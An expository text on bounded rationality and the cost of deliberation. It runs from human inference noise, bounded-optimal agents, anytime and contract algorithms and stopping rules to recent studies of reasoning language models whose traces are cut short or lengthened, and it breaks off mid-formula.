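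Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, ran six experiments in which participants judged the average orientation of a set of striped patches. They tested whether people make one specific wrong assumption, allowing for noise in what their senses first record but ignoring the noise that arises later, when they combine conflicting pieces of information. Evidence that people allow for both kinds of noise would refute this hypothesis, whereas the claim that "people have some unusual prior" can't be refuted in this way.

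Another approach is to give people the correct assumptions and see whether their errors disappear. In *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014) showed participants the prior distribution so they didn't have to learn it, but their responses still varied. After comparing a large set of models, Acerbi and colleagues attributed the variation mainly to noisy estimates of the prior and to variability in the decision process.

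The Drugowitsch Lab (2016) reported that inference was the main source of variability in behaviour, ahead of sensory noise and randomness in choosing actions. This supports Beck and colleagues' view of where the variability arises, but inference can be noisy as well as wrong. Wyart (2018) recommended measuring how consistent people's decisions are, to separate the predictable and unpredictable parts of their errors. This would not completely isolate the effect of wrong assumptions, because a wrong filter that amplifies noise also makes behaviour less predictable.

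### The cost of deciding how much to think

An agent with a perfect model of the world and the right objective still has to compute what to do. Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, judges inference by what it contributes to the agent's goals. He borrows the example of a waiter who brings three dishes to a table. Once the waiter knows who ordered the first two, he infers who gets the third and ignores the countless other conclusions he could draw. The obvious way to build this into an objective is to maximise U − C, where C is a penalty for thinking.

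Suppose the agent visits a new town each day. There are always three routes, worth 10, 9 and 4, but it can't tell which is which without evaluating them, at a cost of 0.5 each. If it chooses blindly, it gets 7.67 on average. If it evaluates two routes at random and takes the better one, it gets 9.67 − 1 = 8.67, and if it evaluates all three, it gets 10 − 1.5 = 8.5. Evaluating two routes therefore gives the highest U − C of these three procedures, although it makes the agent take the second-best route one day in three on average.

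Exact optimisation of U − C can therefore build in regular errors on U. A lecture from the Gershman Lab gives an example in which an agent pays to process evidence. The best policy for such an agent is to apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, but with the evidence weakened:

belief in s ∝ P(evidence | s)^(1/(1+λ)) × P(s)

where λ is the price of processing. If two hypotheses start out equally likely and the evidence is nine times as probable under the first, an agent with no costs becomes 90% confident in the first. With λ = 1, the ratio of nine shrinks to three and the agent stops at 75%. According to the lecture, people in experiments underreact to evidence in this way. The free energy functional, which subtracts an information cost from expected utility, even has random choice as its exact optimum.

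U − C leaves out the cost of comparing the three procedures for choosing a route, which is itself a computation. If the comparison costs the agent 0.5 a day, the agent ends up with 8.17, less than the 8.5 it would have got by evaluating every route without considering the cost. Deciding first whether the comparison was worth making would take more thought. Each new objective subtracts the cost of solving the previous one, giving U − C − C′ and then U − C − C′ − C″, so the agent never reaches an objective that it can maximise without further computation. Simon raised an early form of this objection when he complained about having to work out the right moment to stop searching.

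The statistician I. J. Good coined the term "type II rationality" in 1971 for maximising expected utility with the costs of deliberation taken into account. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian considered what this would require of a chess program with a time limit for each move. In their view, the program would have to examine whichever sequence of positions led it to the best move it could find in the time. Choosing that sequence may be harder than choosing a move. Practical programs use a rough rule for when to stop searching, which ends the regress but does not guarantee that they maximise U − C exactly.

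### Choosing the best program

A standard that nobody can meet may be the wrong standard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak. A person with only 140 independent beliefs would have to check about 1.4 × 10⁴² combinations to make sure they were consistent, which would take an extremely fast supercomputer 20 billion years. Some philosophers conclude that rationality can't require complete consistency, while others keep it as an ideal that people should approach as closely as they can.

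Russell and Subramanian changed the standard. Instead of asking for the best action, or the best deliberation before each action, they asked for the best program that a given machine can run. To find the value of a program l on a machine M, run it in each environment it might face, score the resulting history with the utility function, and take the average:

V(l, M) = Σ P(E) × U(history produced by l running on M in E)

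where E runs over the possible environments. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program with the highest V among those that its machine can run.

This definition needs no separate penalty for thinking, because the world carries on while the program computes and any harm from the delay appears in the history. A chess program that searches every line to the end would find the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so it would lose on time and get a low V. Any time a program spends deciding how much to think also affects V. A bounded-optimal program just runs, without having to justify each deliberation by a further one as Good's agent did.

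A computer with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected results in tournament chess. Russell and Subramanian could not yet name that program for a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory, and they turned to an easier problem.

### The mail sorter

A sorting machine reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. The next letter arrives at an unpredictable time, and the machine must then sort the current one using its best reading so far. Its program runs a list of recognisers in turn, each with a known running time and accuracy.

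Suppose that a fast recogniser takes 1 second and is right 60% of the time, a slow one takes 4 seconds and is right 90% of the time, and the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within 10 seconds. The fast recogniser finishes in time for 90% of letters, so on its own it sorts 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% correctly. The slow one finishes for 60% of letters and also sorts 54% correctly. A program that runs the fast one and then the slow one uses the fast reading if the next letter arrives between 1 and 5 seconds, and the slow reading after that. It sorts

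0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 69%

of letters correctly. If the machine knew exactly when the next letter would arrive, it would need only the most accurate recogniser that could finish in time.

Russell and Subramanian gave a method for finding the best list and tested it in simulation on 40 recognisers. At the most favourable arrival rate, about six letters a minute, the best list did about 7% better than the best single recogniser on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable.

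The sorter still makes decision errors. If a letter arrives early, the machine may send the previous one to the wrong bin, even though the slow recogniser would have read it correctly from the same image. A different program might have done better on that letter, but no other program on the list-running machine beats the bounded-optimal one on average, so choosing it is not an error.

### Close enough on a faster machine

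Finding the very best program is usually too difficult, and the answer may change with small details of the machine. Russell and Subramanian therefore proposed a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. It resembles the practice in computer science of ignoring constant factors when comparing how fast algorithms are. A program l meets this standard if there is some fixed number k such that, in every sufficiently complex class of environments,

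V*(l, kM) ≥ V*(l′, M)

for every rival program l′. Here kM is a machine k times as fast as M, and V* is a program's value in the worst environment of a given complexity. In other words, a faster machine would make up for whatever is wrong with the program.

They used this standard to build a program that handles any pattern of deadlines, provided something signals when the deadline arrives. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, and so on, keeping the best answer so far. Suppose the interruption comes after 7 seconds. No program on the original machine could have a better answer by then than the one designed for 8 seconds. The combined program finishes its 8-second stage within 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds, or 3.75 seconds on a machine four times as fast. The same reasoning works for any interruption, so k is 4 in this simple case.

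Without a signal, the combined program can't tell when to stop. When the penalty for delay is known in advance, Russell and Subramanian give the program an aspiration level, as in Simon's satisficing. Someone has to calculate this level for the program beforehand.

### The designer's problem

Bounded optimality moves the regress from the agent to its designer. The agent does not need to check whether its program is the best one, but the designer does, and her time and computing power are also limited.

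The designer's position is easier than the agent's in one respect, because she can think once and use the result for many decisions. In the example of the new towns, comparing the three procedures lost 0.5, and evaluating two routes instead of all three gained only 0.17 a day. An agent that repeats the comparison every morning therefore loses more than it gains, but a designer who makes it once recovers the loss after three days.

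But she compared only three programs. A satisficer that evaluates routes in random order and stops when it finds one worth 10 needs two evaluations on average. It gets 10 − 1 = 9 a day, compared with 8.67 for the program she chose. To be sure that no other program was better, she would have to examine every program the machine could run.

A designer can sometimes limit what she loses by stopping early. Russell and Subramanian considered one who learns recognisers from examples. If each recogniser is within 0.02 of the best accuracy for its running time, and she estimates each one's accuracy to within 0.01, the program she builds falls short of the bounded-optimal one by at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04. The guarantee holds with high probability and assumes that the letters she trains on resemble those the machine will later sort.

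The designer also supplies the utility function and the probabilities of the different environments. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent, which need not represent it. If the designer gives too little weight to missorted letters, or assumes that letters arrive more slowly than they do, the program she calculates to be best may not be the best one for the actual sorting office.

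## Deliberation stopped before it converges

The mail sorter needs a reading ready whenever the next letter arrives. In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) described a robot with a similar problem. It has to recognise each object on a conveyor belt before the object reaches the end. Objects emerge from behind a partition at irregular intervals, so the robot has plenty of time for some and hardly any for others. The longer it analyses an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly.

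### Anytime algorithms

A conventional program gives no answer until it finishes, which makes it a poor choice for the robot. Dean and Boddy proposed using what they called anytime algorithms. The robot can suspend and resume such an algorithm with almost no overhead, and can stop it at any moment and still get an answer. The answers improve in some well-behaved way as the algorithm runs. Newton's method for square roots is a simple example. Starting from a guess of 1 for the square root of 2, it gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.41422, and the user can stop at any of these.

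Eric Horvitz had reached a similar idea while working on medical decision systems at Stanford. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, Horvitz (1987) complained that computer scientists usually treated a finished solution as valuable and an unfinished one as worthless. He wanted methods whose value rises steadily with time, drops only a little when that time is cut slightly short, a property he called graceful degradation, and which reach the full answer given enough time.

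A performance profile is a graph of an algorithm's expected quality against its running time. Dean and Boddy distinguished several shapes. In a one-shot profile, quality is zero until some moment and constant afterwards, as with a conventional program. In a linear profile, every second adds the same amount. In a profile with diminishing returns, each second adds no more than the one before. A convenient example of diminishing returns is

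Q(t) = 1 − exp(−t/2)

where t is the time in seconds and 1 is the quality of a perfect answer. Quality reaches 0.39 after one second, 0.63 after two, 0.86 after four and 0.95 after six.

Profiles also show how to divide time between problems. If returns diminish, the robot should always spend the next moment on the object for which it would gain most. Suppose it has six seconds for two objects with the profile above, and a correct response to the second is worth three times as much. It should spend 1.9 seconds on the first object and 4.1 on the second, because another moment would then gain the same amount on either. Dean and Boddy gave a procedure for objects with different deadlines that works backwards from the last deadline.

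### Algorithms that need to know the deadline

Some algorithms can use extra time well, but only if the amount is specified in advance. A route planner might use a coarse map if it has one second and a fine one if it has a minute. If someone interrupts it after 30 seconds of a one-minute run, it may have no route at all. Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein called these contract algorithms in 1991, to distinguish them from interruptible ones. As Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002) note in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, contract algorithms are often easier to design and maintain, but interruptible ones are more widely useful.

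The repeated doubling that Russell and Subramanian used for unknown deadlines turns any contract algorithm into an interruptible one. A scheduler runs contracts of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds and so on, and the worst time to interrupt it is just before a contract ends. Just short of 15 seconds, for example, the scheduler has spent almost 8 seconds on a contract that has produced nothing, and its best answer comes from the 4-second contract. In general, a contract of 2ⁿ seconds ends after 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 seconds, and the longest contract completed before it lasted 2ⁿ⁻¹. The ratio of the two is

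(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) / 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 4 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹

which approaches 4 as n grows. This is the speed-up that Russell and Subramanian's program needed.

If each contract is a times as long as the previous one, this factor becomes a²/(a − 1). It is 4.5 both when a is 3, because an interruption can waste a very long contract, and when a is 1.5, because the scheduler repeats so much work. Doubling gives the minimum of 4. No other sequence on a single processor does better, and Bernstein and colleagues credit the proof to Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing's 1999 paper, *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*. According to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), only doubling schedules achieve 4, under very mild assumptions. With m processors, Bernstein and colleagues showed that the best factor is (m + 1)^((m+1)/m)/m, which is about 2.6 for two processors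 and 1.4 for ten.

The factor applies to time, so its effect on quality depends on the profile. With the profile above, an interruption at 4 seconds might leave the user with the result of a contract only slightly longer than 1 second, with a quality of about 0.39 instead of 0.86. At 40 seconds, the result would come from a contract of at least 10 seconds and have a quality of 0.99 or more, so the loss in quality would be almost zero.

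A forecast of the interruption can help. Suppose a hospital expects to consult a diagnostic program in 60 seconds. The scheduler can adjust its contracts so that a 30-second contract ends at exactly that time, which reduces the factor from 4 to 2. But if the doctor asks a moment early, the longest completed contract is only 15 seconds long and the factor is 4 again. In *Contract Scheduling With Predictions*, Angelopoulos and Kamali (2020) suggested finishing the long contract a little before the predicted time. If it ends at 54 seconds, it lasts 27 seconds and the factor at 60 seconds is 2.2, but its result is ready even if the doctor asks up to 10% early.

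A forecast that gives a probability distribution is less fragile. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) showed that a scheduler with such a forecast can always get the factor down to about 2.77 on average and still guarantee 4 if the forecast is wrong. For the distribution that is hardest to exploit, small errors in the forecast do little harm.

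Randomness can also help against a badly timed interruption, for the same reason it helps in matching pennies. In the related problem of online bidding, a player makes increasing bids until one reaches a hidden target, then pays the sum of all the bids. Angelopoulos and Simon (2025) note in *Learning-Augmented Online Bidding in Stochastic Settings* that a player who uses no randomness may pay up to four times the target. Choosing the scale of the bids at random can reduce this to about 2.72 times on average, because an opponent can no longer place the target just above a bid.

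### When to stop

Often nobody interrupts the agent, and it has to decide for itself when to act. Let Q(t) be the expected quality of its answer after t seconds and C(t) the cost of the time. The agent wants to maximise

N(t) = Q(t) − C(t)

If another moment would add more quality than it costs, the agent should continue, and if it would add less, the agent should already have stopped. The best time to stop is therefore when the two are equal:

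Q′(t) = C′(t)

where the dashes mark rates of change. With the profile 1 − exp(−t/2) and a cost of 0.05 a second, the condition is

0.5 × exp(−t/2) = 0.05

so exp(−t/2) = 0.1 and t = 2 ln 10, or about 4.6 seconds. The answer then has a quality of 0.90, and subtracting 0.23 for the time leaves 0.67.

This agent stops at the optimal time, but the quality of its answer is still 0.10 below that of the best one. If quality is the chance of having found the best option, the agent makes a decision error one time in ten. With this profile, the gap is twice the cost per second, so doubling the cost to 0.1 widens the gap to 0.20 and makes the agent stop earlier, at 3.2 seconds. At a cost of 0.5 or more, the agent should act without deliberating.

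The stopping time does not have to be precise. If each second of deliberation subtracts 0.05 from the value of the answer, stopping at 3 seconds gives a net value of 0.63 and stopping at 6 gives 0.65, both close to the maximum of 0.67. But the quality of the answers is 0.78 at 3 seconds and 0.95 at 6, so two agents with almost the same net value may make mistakes at very different rates.

Horvitz treated delay differently in his example of a patient in intensive care who is struggling to breathe. A program has to estimate the probability of a condition before it decides on a costly treatment. Delay multiplies the value of any answer by D(t), which falls from 1 towards 0, so the program should maximise Q(t) × D(t). If D(t) is exp(−t/18), the best time to stop is again 4.6 seconds. If the patient gets worse and D(t) becomes exp(−t/2), the program should stop after 1.4 seconds, with a quality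 of only 0.5.

Urgency can also change which method is best. Suppose a cruder method has the profile 0.7 × (1 − exp(−2t)), so it improves quickly but never exceeds 0.7. If each method is stopped at its best time, the original is worth 0.70 and the crude one 0.62 with the slower decay. With the faster decay, the crude method is better, at 0.37 compared with 0.25. Horvitz described such a switch between two ways of estimating the probability, and noted that in a severe emergency a stored default may be worth more than any computed answer.

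The rule of equal rates depends on diminishing returns. Suppose a program produces a perfect answer, worth 1, after 10 seconds and nothing before. If each second of delay subtracts 0.05, running the program is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, but an agent that compared only the next second's gain and loss would never start it. The agent has to look further ahead, and it may also need to check the computation's progress, because a profile is only an average and a particular problem may be easier or harder than usual. *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* presents a method that looks ahead in this way and accounts for the value lost to each check. The problem becomes harder when one anytime algorithm feeds its results into another, which Zilberstein (1996) surveyed in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*.

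### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

An agent can decide when to stop based on the evidence rather than the time elapsed. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, does this for a choice between two hypotheses. The agent takes one observation at a time and, after each, calculates how many times more probable all the observations so far are under one hypothesis than under the other. It stops when this ratio is high enough or low enough.

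Suppose the agent wants to know whether the bridge on route A is open, and at first considers both answers equally likely. Drivers coming the other way each give an independent report that is right 75% of the time. One report of an open bridge is three times as probable if the bridge really is open, and a report that it is closed cancels this out. If reports of one kind outnumber the other by d, the ratio is 3ᵈ, so the chance that the majority is wrong is

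1 / (1 + 3ᵈ)

The agent picks a lead in advance and stops when either side reaches it. That choice alone fixes its error rate.

| Lead required | Error rate | Average number of reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1 |
| 2 | 10% | 3.2 |
| 3 | 3.6% | 5.6 |
| 4 | 1.2% | 7.8 |

The test saves time because it stops early when the evidence is clear. With a required lead of three, 44% of runs end after three reports, and 10% take more than nine. An agent that always collected the same number of reports and followed the majority would need 11 to get its error rate below 3.6%. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low as Wald's needs fewer observations on average.

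The best lead depends on the loss from gathering a report compared with the loss from a wrong answer. Going from a lead of two to a lead of three prevents about 6.4 errors in every 100 decisions and takes an average of 2.4 more reports per decision. By the rule of equal rates, applied here to whole reports, the larger lead is worthwhile if the loss from gathering a report is less than about 2.7% of the loss from an error.

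If the drivers' reports mislead the agent, its wrong answer is a bad outcome but not a decision error. But an agent can run the same test on samples from its own memory or its own model of the world. A chess program, for example, might compare two moves by playing out random continuations of each until one has won clearly more often. The samples add no information beyond what follows from the rules and the position, so if the program stops after a misleading run and picks the worse move, it has made a decision error.

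### The direction of the mistake

Mistakes from a sequential test look random because they depend on which reports or samples come first. Other procedures make the same mistake every time they stop early. If an agent examines the routes in the order C, B, A and always stops after two, it takes route B on every trip and loses 1 each time. If it stops after one, it takes route C and loses 6. With a random order, the agent that stops after two would take route B on only one trip in three, so the frequency of mistakes depends on the order of search as well as its length.

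A less obvious example is value iteration, a standard method for planning when rewards lie several steps ahead. Suppose an agent in a corridor can walk two steps left to a reward of 1 or six steps right to a reward of 10. Reaching either reward ends the task. The agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 for each step after the first, so going left is worth 0.9 and going right is worth 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9.

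Value iteration starts by giving every square in the corridor a value of zero. It then sweeps through the squares repeatedly, and in each sweep it gives every square the value

V(s) = max over steps of [reward for the step + 0.9 × previous value of the next square]

The agent takes whichever step had the highest value from its own square in the latest sweep. In the first sweep, only the squares next to the rewards get a value above zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer either direction. With each further sweep, the rewards affect values one square further along the corridor. The small reward affects the agent's square in the second sweep, so the agent goes left. It would still go left after the third, fourth or fifth sweep, because the large reward is too far away to affect its square. In the sixth sweep, the value of going right rises to 5.9, and the agent goes right.

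An agent that stops after two to five sweeps makes the same choice in each case, and therefore gets 5 less than it would after six. If each sweep subtracts 0.2, the agent ends up with 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 after two sweeps and 5.9 − 1.2 = 4.7 after six. An agent that considered only the gain from the next sweep would stop after two. Truncated value iteration specifically neglects distant rewards, so the agent looks impatient. An agent that planned to the end but had a discount factor below 0.56 would also go left.

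### Samplers and anchoring

When a problem has too many possibilities to list, programs often estimate an answer by sampling. A common method, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, starts from an initial guess and repeatedly proposes small random changes to it. It always accepts a change to a more probable value and sometimes accepts a change to a less probable one. Over many steps, it visits values about in proportion to their probabilities, but after only a few steps it is probably still close to the initial guess.

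Suppose the initial guess is 40, the correct estimate is 100, and each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap on average. The average estimate is 79 after 10 steps and 97 after 30. If the penalty is 1 for each unit of error and 0.5 for each step, another step is worth taking only while the gap exceeds 5. The sampler should therefore stop at about 95, or at about 105 if it started from 160, so it errs toward its starting point even when it stops at the best time.

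People show a similar bias, which psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

Falk Lieder, Tom Griffiths, Quentin Huys and Noah Goodman (2018) argued in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* that people adjust their first guess much as a sampler does, and stop when further adjustment is no longer worth the time. Their model reproduced ten known findings about anchoring, including that paying people to be accurate reduces the bias when they came up with the first guess themselves, but often has little effect when an experimenter supplied it.

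Reproducing known findings is a weak test, because a modeller can choose a model that fits them. In a companion paper, *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, the same researchers tested a new prediction. If people stop adjusting when the cost of time outweighs the gain in accuracy, they should move less far from the anchor when the time cost is higher and further when the error cost is higher. In the estimation task, the researchers controlled what participants knew, varied the two costs separately and let participants spend as long as they liked on each estimate. The results of two experiments matched the prediction, whether participants had generated the anchor themselves or received it.

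These results are good evidence that people control how far they adjust. They are weaker evidence that people adjust by sampling, because any gradual adjustment would respond to the two costs in the same direction as sampling would. They also don't show that all anchoring comes from stopping early. Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack proposed that when people consider whether the answer might be 65, they recall facts that fit 65, and these facts influence their estimate. By that account, someone with plenty of time who kept drawing on the same facts would still be biased.

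### Why more time may not help

Dean and Boddy assumed in their analysis that utility increases steadily, and Bernstein and colleagues likewise assumed that an algorithm's quality never falls as it gets more time. A designer has to show that her algorithm meets this condition. The agent that compares routes meets it because it can score each route correctly and keep the best so far. Even then, quality may stop rising long before the agent finds the best route.

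One reason deliberation can converge on the wrong answer is a local optimum. Suppose a planner starts with route B and changes one street at a time, accepting only changes that help. The better route, A, differs from B by three streets, and every route in between is worse than B. The planner will stay on B however long it runs, so it has converged, but on the wrong route. To reach A it needs a different method, such as starting again from random routes or sometimes accepting a change for the worse. Simulated annealing does the latter, accepting fewer such changes as it goes on.

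In games, a longer search can make the choice worse. In 1973 Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and world correspondence chess champion, described one way this happens and called it the horizon effect. Suppose a program searches four half-moves ahead, and its opponent can capture a trapped bishop within those four. By giving up a pawn with a threat that the opponent has to answer, the program can delay the capture until the fifth or sixth half-move. The bishop is then still on the board at the end of the search, so the program scores the sacrifice as losing only a pawn. It plays the sacrifice and later loses the bishop too. A program that searched only one half-move ahead would not have detected the threat to the bishop and would have kept its pawn. Chess programmers reduce the problem by continuing the search past its normal limit until no captures or similarly disruptive moves remain.

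Around 1980, the computer scientist Dana Nau found a more general problem, which he called pathology. A game program usually can't search to the end of the game, so it estimates who is winning in the positions at its search limit and works backwards from there. If those estimates contain errors, working backwards can increase them.

Suppose a player chooses between two moves, each of which allows his opponent two replies. The sound move leaves him winning after either reply, while the unsound move loses to one of them. He misjudges each position 10% of the time, independently of the others, and tosses a coin if both moves look equally good. If he evaluates only the positions immediately after his own moves, he picks the sound move 90% of the time.

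Now let him look one step further and evaluate the positions after each reply. The sound move looks sound only if he judges both replies correctly, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. The unsound move looks sound if he misses the winning reply and judges the other correctly, which happens 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the time. His chance of picking the sound move is now

(1 + 0.81 − 0.09) / 2 = 86%

so he does worse after looking further ahead. To do as well as before, he would have to misjudge the later positions only 7% of the time.

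Nau demonstrated the effect in a game that Judea Pearl invented. The players begin with a board of randomly placed ones and zeros. They take turns cutting it in half, one player vertically and the other horizontally, and discarding one half. The last remaining square decides the winner. Programs that searched deeper chose worse moves, unless they could search to the end of the game. When Nau instead filled the board so that positions close together in the game had similar values, the effect disappeared.

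This helps explain why deeper search usually improves play in chess. A strong position tends to lead to other strong positions, so the errors at the search limit are far from independent. But in *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), Nau, Mitja Luštrek and colleagues found that looking further ahead sometimes led to worse decisions in all four problems they tested: two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the eight-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. In simulations, this pathology was more likely when positions had many possible moves, when neighbouring positions differed greatly in value, and when the evaluation could distinguish only a few levels of quality.

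## Language models whose reasoning is cut short or prolonged

Deeper search sometimes made game programs choose worse moves, and researchers have looked for a similar effect in language models. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model works on the problem in an intermediate text, called a trace or chain of thought, before writing its answer. Researchers can stop the trace early or ask for a longer one, then score the answer. A limit they set on the trace's length is called a thinking budget.

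If reasoning models behaved as anytime algorithms should, stopping them early would still produce a usable answer, and stopping them later would produce one at least as good on average.

### Forced stops

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested this mainly on three models with public weights: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. The problems came from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and three sources of mathematics questions: GSM8K (school word problems), the harder MATH-500, and AIME (an American competition). Each model first solved a problem without interruption. The researchers then replayed its reasoning trace and interrupted it after the first 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. In a forced stop, they closed the trace so that the model had to go straight to its answer.

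Accuracy rose almost steadily with the share of the trace that the model had completed. Magistral was a partial exception, because on some tasks it did slightly better when stopped late than when it finished. The researchers sorted the AIME problems by the length of the full trace, as a rough measure of difficulty. For the three main models, stopping early did almost no harm on the easiest problems, and little on the hardest because the models usually got those wrong anyway. The losses were mostly on problems of medium difficulty.

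These results overstate how well the models stop. After stopping early on a hard problem, they often continued reasoning inside the answer, which could be ten times its normal length. When writing programs, they reasoned in code comments. Suppose a model normally writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer. If it stops after a tenth of the reasoning, it should use 1,500 tokens in total, but with an answer ten times as long it uses 6,000. A user who needed the answer at once would have to wait for the extra reasoning. When Wu and colleagues made the models begin with the final answer on mathematics problems, the responses were usually shorter but less accurate.

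This leakage also makes it hard to tell how much progress the model had made when its trace was cut, since it may have solved the problem afterwards. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with experiments that cut a trace and then give the model a fixed budget for further reasoning. A success may mean that the model had made progress before the cut, or only that the extra budget was enough to solve the problem from scratch. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers also measured how often the model succeeded when it started from an empty trace with various budgets.

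An unfinished trace may also contain more information than the model can use when it is forced to answer. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), a separate model called Jev answered from the unfinished traces of seven reasoning models. Jev's answers were clearly more accurate than the models' own forced answers in 21 of 35 combinations of model and benchmark, and clearly less accurate in none. Jev may just be better at answering, but the result suggests that some of the accuracy lost in a forced stop is lost when the model turns its reasoning into an answer.

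Developers can train models to cope better with early stops. *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) describes an objective that rewards correct answers across a whole range of budgets:

J = Σ P(b) × A(b)

where b is a budget, P(b) is the weight the developer gives it and A(b) is the model's accuracy when its trace stops there. Suppose one model is right 30% of the time at half the budget and 90% at the full budget, while another is right 70% and 80% of the time. Training that considers only finished traces favours the first model. With equal weights on the two budgets, the first scores 60% and the second 75%.

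### Requests to hurry

Wu and colleagues also left the trace open and asked the models to answer faster. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS generally wrote less, and Magistral changed little. Accuracy stayed about the same on easy problems but fell by up to 30% on harder ones. Much of this loss came from what the researchers call panic, in which a model ends its reasoning almost immediately after the request. They counted a case as panic if the model used less than 1% of its remaining space, and this rule agreed with human judgment in 90% of a sample of 50.

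In one example, GPT-OSS had to find the chance that a lottery player matched all four numbers, given that she had matched at least two. It had worked out that 115 of the 210 possible draws would match at least two, so the correct answer was 1/115. After the request to hurry, it ended its reasoning trace, repeated the count correctly in its answer and then gave the result as 1/105.

GPT-OSS-20B's panic rate on AIME was 31% when the request came 30% of the way through the trace, but 5% when it came 90% of the way through. The larger GPT-OSS-120B had a higher overall panic rate. Teaching a model to reason briefly may not help either. Qwen3-8B's panic rate on AIME at the 30% point rose from 3.8% to 13.1% when it used a method for writing compact traces.

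The largest drop in the study, up to 60%, occurred when Wu and colleagues changed the problem while the model was working on it. For example, a model might start counting paths across an 18 × 18 grid and then be told that the grid was 8 × 8. Models often treated the correction as doubtful and carried on with the original problem. Adding a short note, written as if by the model, to confirm that the correction came from the user solved this on GSM8K and MATH-500 but only partly on AIME and the programming problems.

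### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Stopping a model's reasoning early can show whether it loses accuracy by reasoning less than usual, but not whether it would gain accuracy by reasoning more. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks on which longer reasoning made models less accurate. In one, a model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, then reads one to five irrelevant mathematical statements, and is then asked how many fruits there are. The answer is two in all 2,500 questions.

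The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled setup, they asked for more or less thinking and usually specified a budget. In the natural setup, they let the model determine the length, collected five responses to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. In both setups, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30%, but only in the natural setup. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, perhaps partly because it wrote shorter reasoning traces.

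In the traces, models were distracted by the irrelevant statements, considered the simple answer, and then returned to the distractors, which may explain why more thought did not help. Unlike the agent that compares routes, a language model may have no reliable way to score its draft answers, so it can find the right one and then abandon it.

The researchers designed these tasks to find failures, so the results do not show how common such failures are. Longer reasoning did not have this effect on four standard sets of arithmetic problems, including GSM8K and GSM-IC, whose problems contain irrelevant information. When the distractor was computer code, the effect varied by model. With a larger reasoning budget, o3 became more accurate, while Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80%. When models had to predict grades from data with misleading features, more reasoning led some models to rely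 on those features, but a few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

### The budget allowed and the length used

A model may not use all of a larger reasoning budget, and a long trace may be a sign that it is struggling. On logic puzzles with many interlocking clues, o3-mini became more accurate as its budget rose, yet in the natural setup its longer responses were less accurate than its shorter ones. If a model writes more when it is confused, its longest responses will tend to be wrong even if the extra reasoning does no harm. *Concise-9B* (2026) reports that larger budgets also helped the newer Qwen3.5-9B, but that its longer traces were less often correct, partly because hard problems require more work.

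Curves that show accuracy falling with length can also mislead because the problems left unfinished at longer lengths tend to be harder. Suppose a model is working on 60 easy problems and 40 hard ones. If stopped after 1,000 tokens, it would get 90% of the easy problems and 30% of the hard ones right, or 66% overall. By 2,000 tokens it has finished all the easy problems and would get 40% of the hard ones right. Accuracy among the unfinished traces has fallen from 66% to 40%, although the model has improved on the problems it is still working on.

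*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) found this effect in real models. Accuracy among unfinished traces fell after about 2,000 tokens, but only because the set of unfinished traces changed. Traces that were still running improved by 8.5 percentage points in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 20 points in a 7-billion-parameter one. A rule that stopped every trace when this accuracy began to fall would have lost those gains.

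Gema and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing responses to the same questions. Their natural setup still cannot show whether length caused the errors. The controlled setup is better evidence because the researchers chose the reasoning budgets, although the models followed them only loosely.

### Wrong in the same way or in different ways

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model makes the same mistake every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question many times and split their errors into two parts:

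error = bias² + variance

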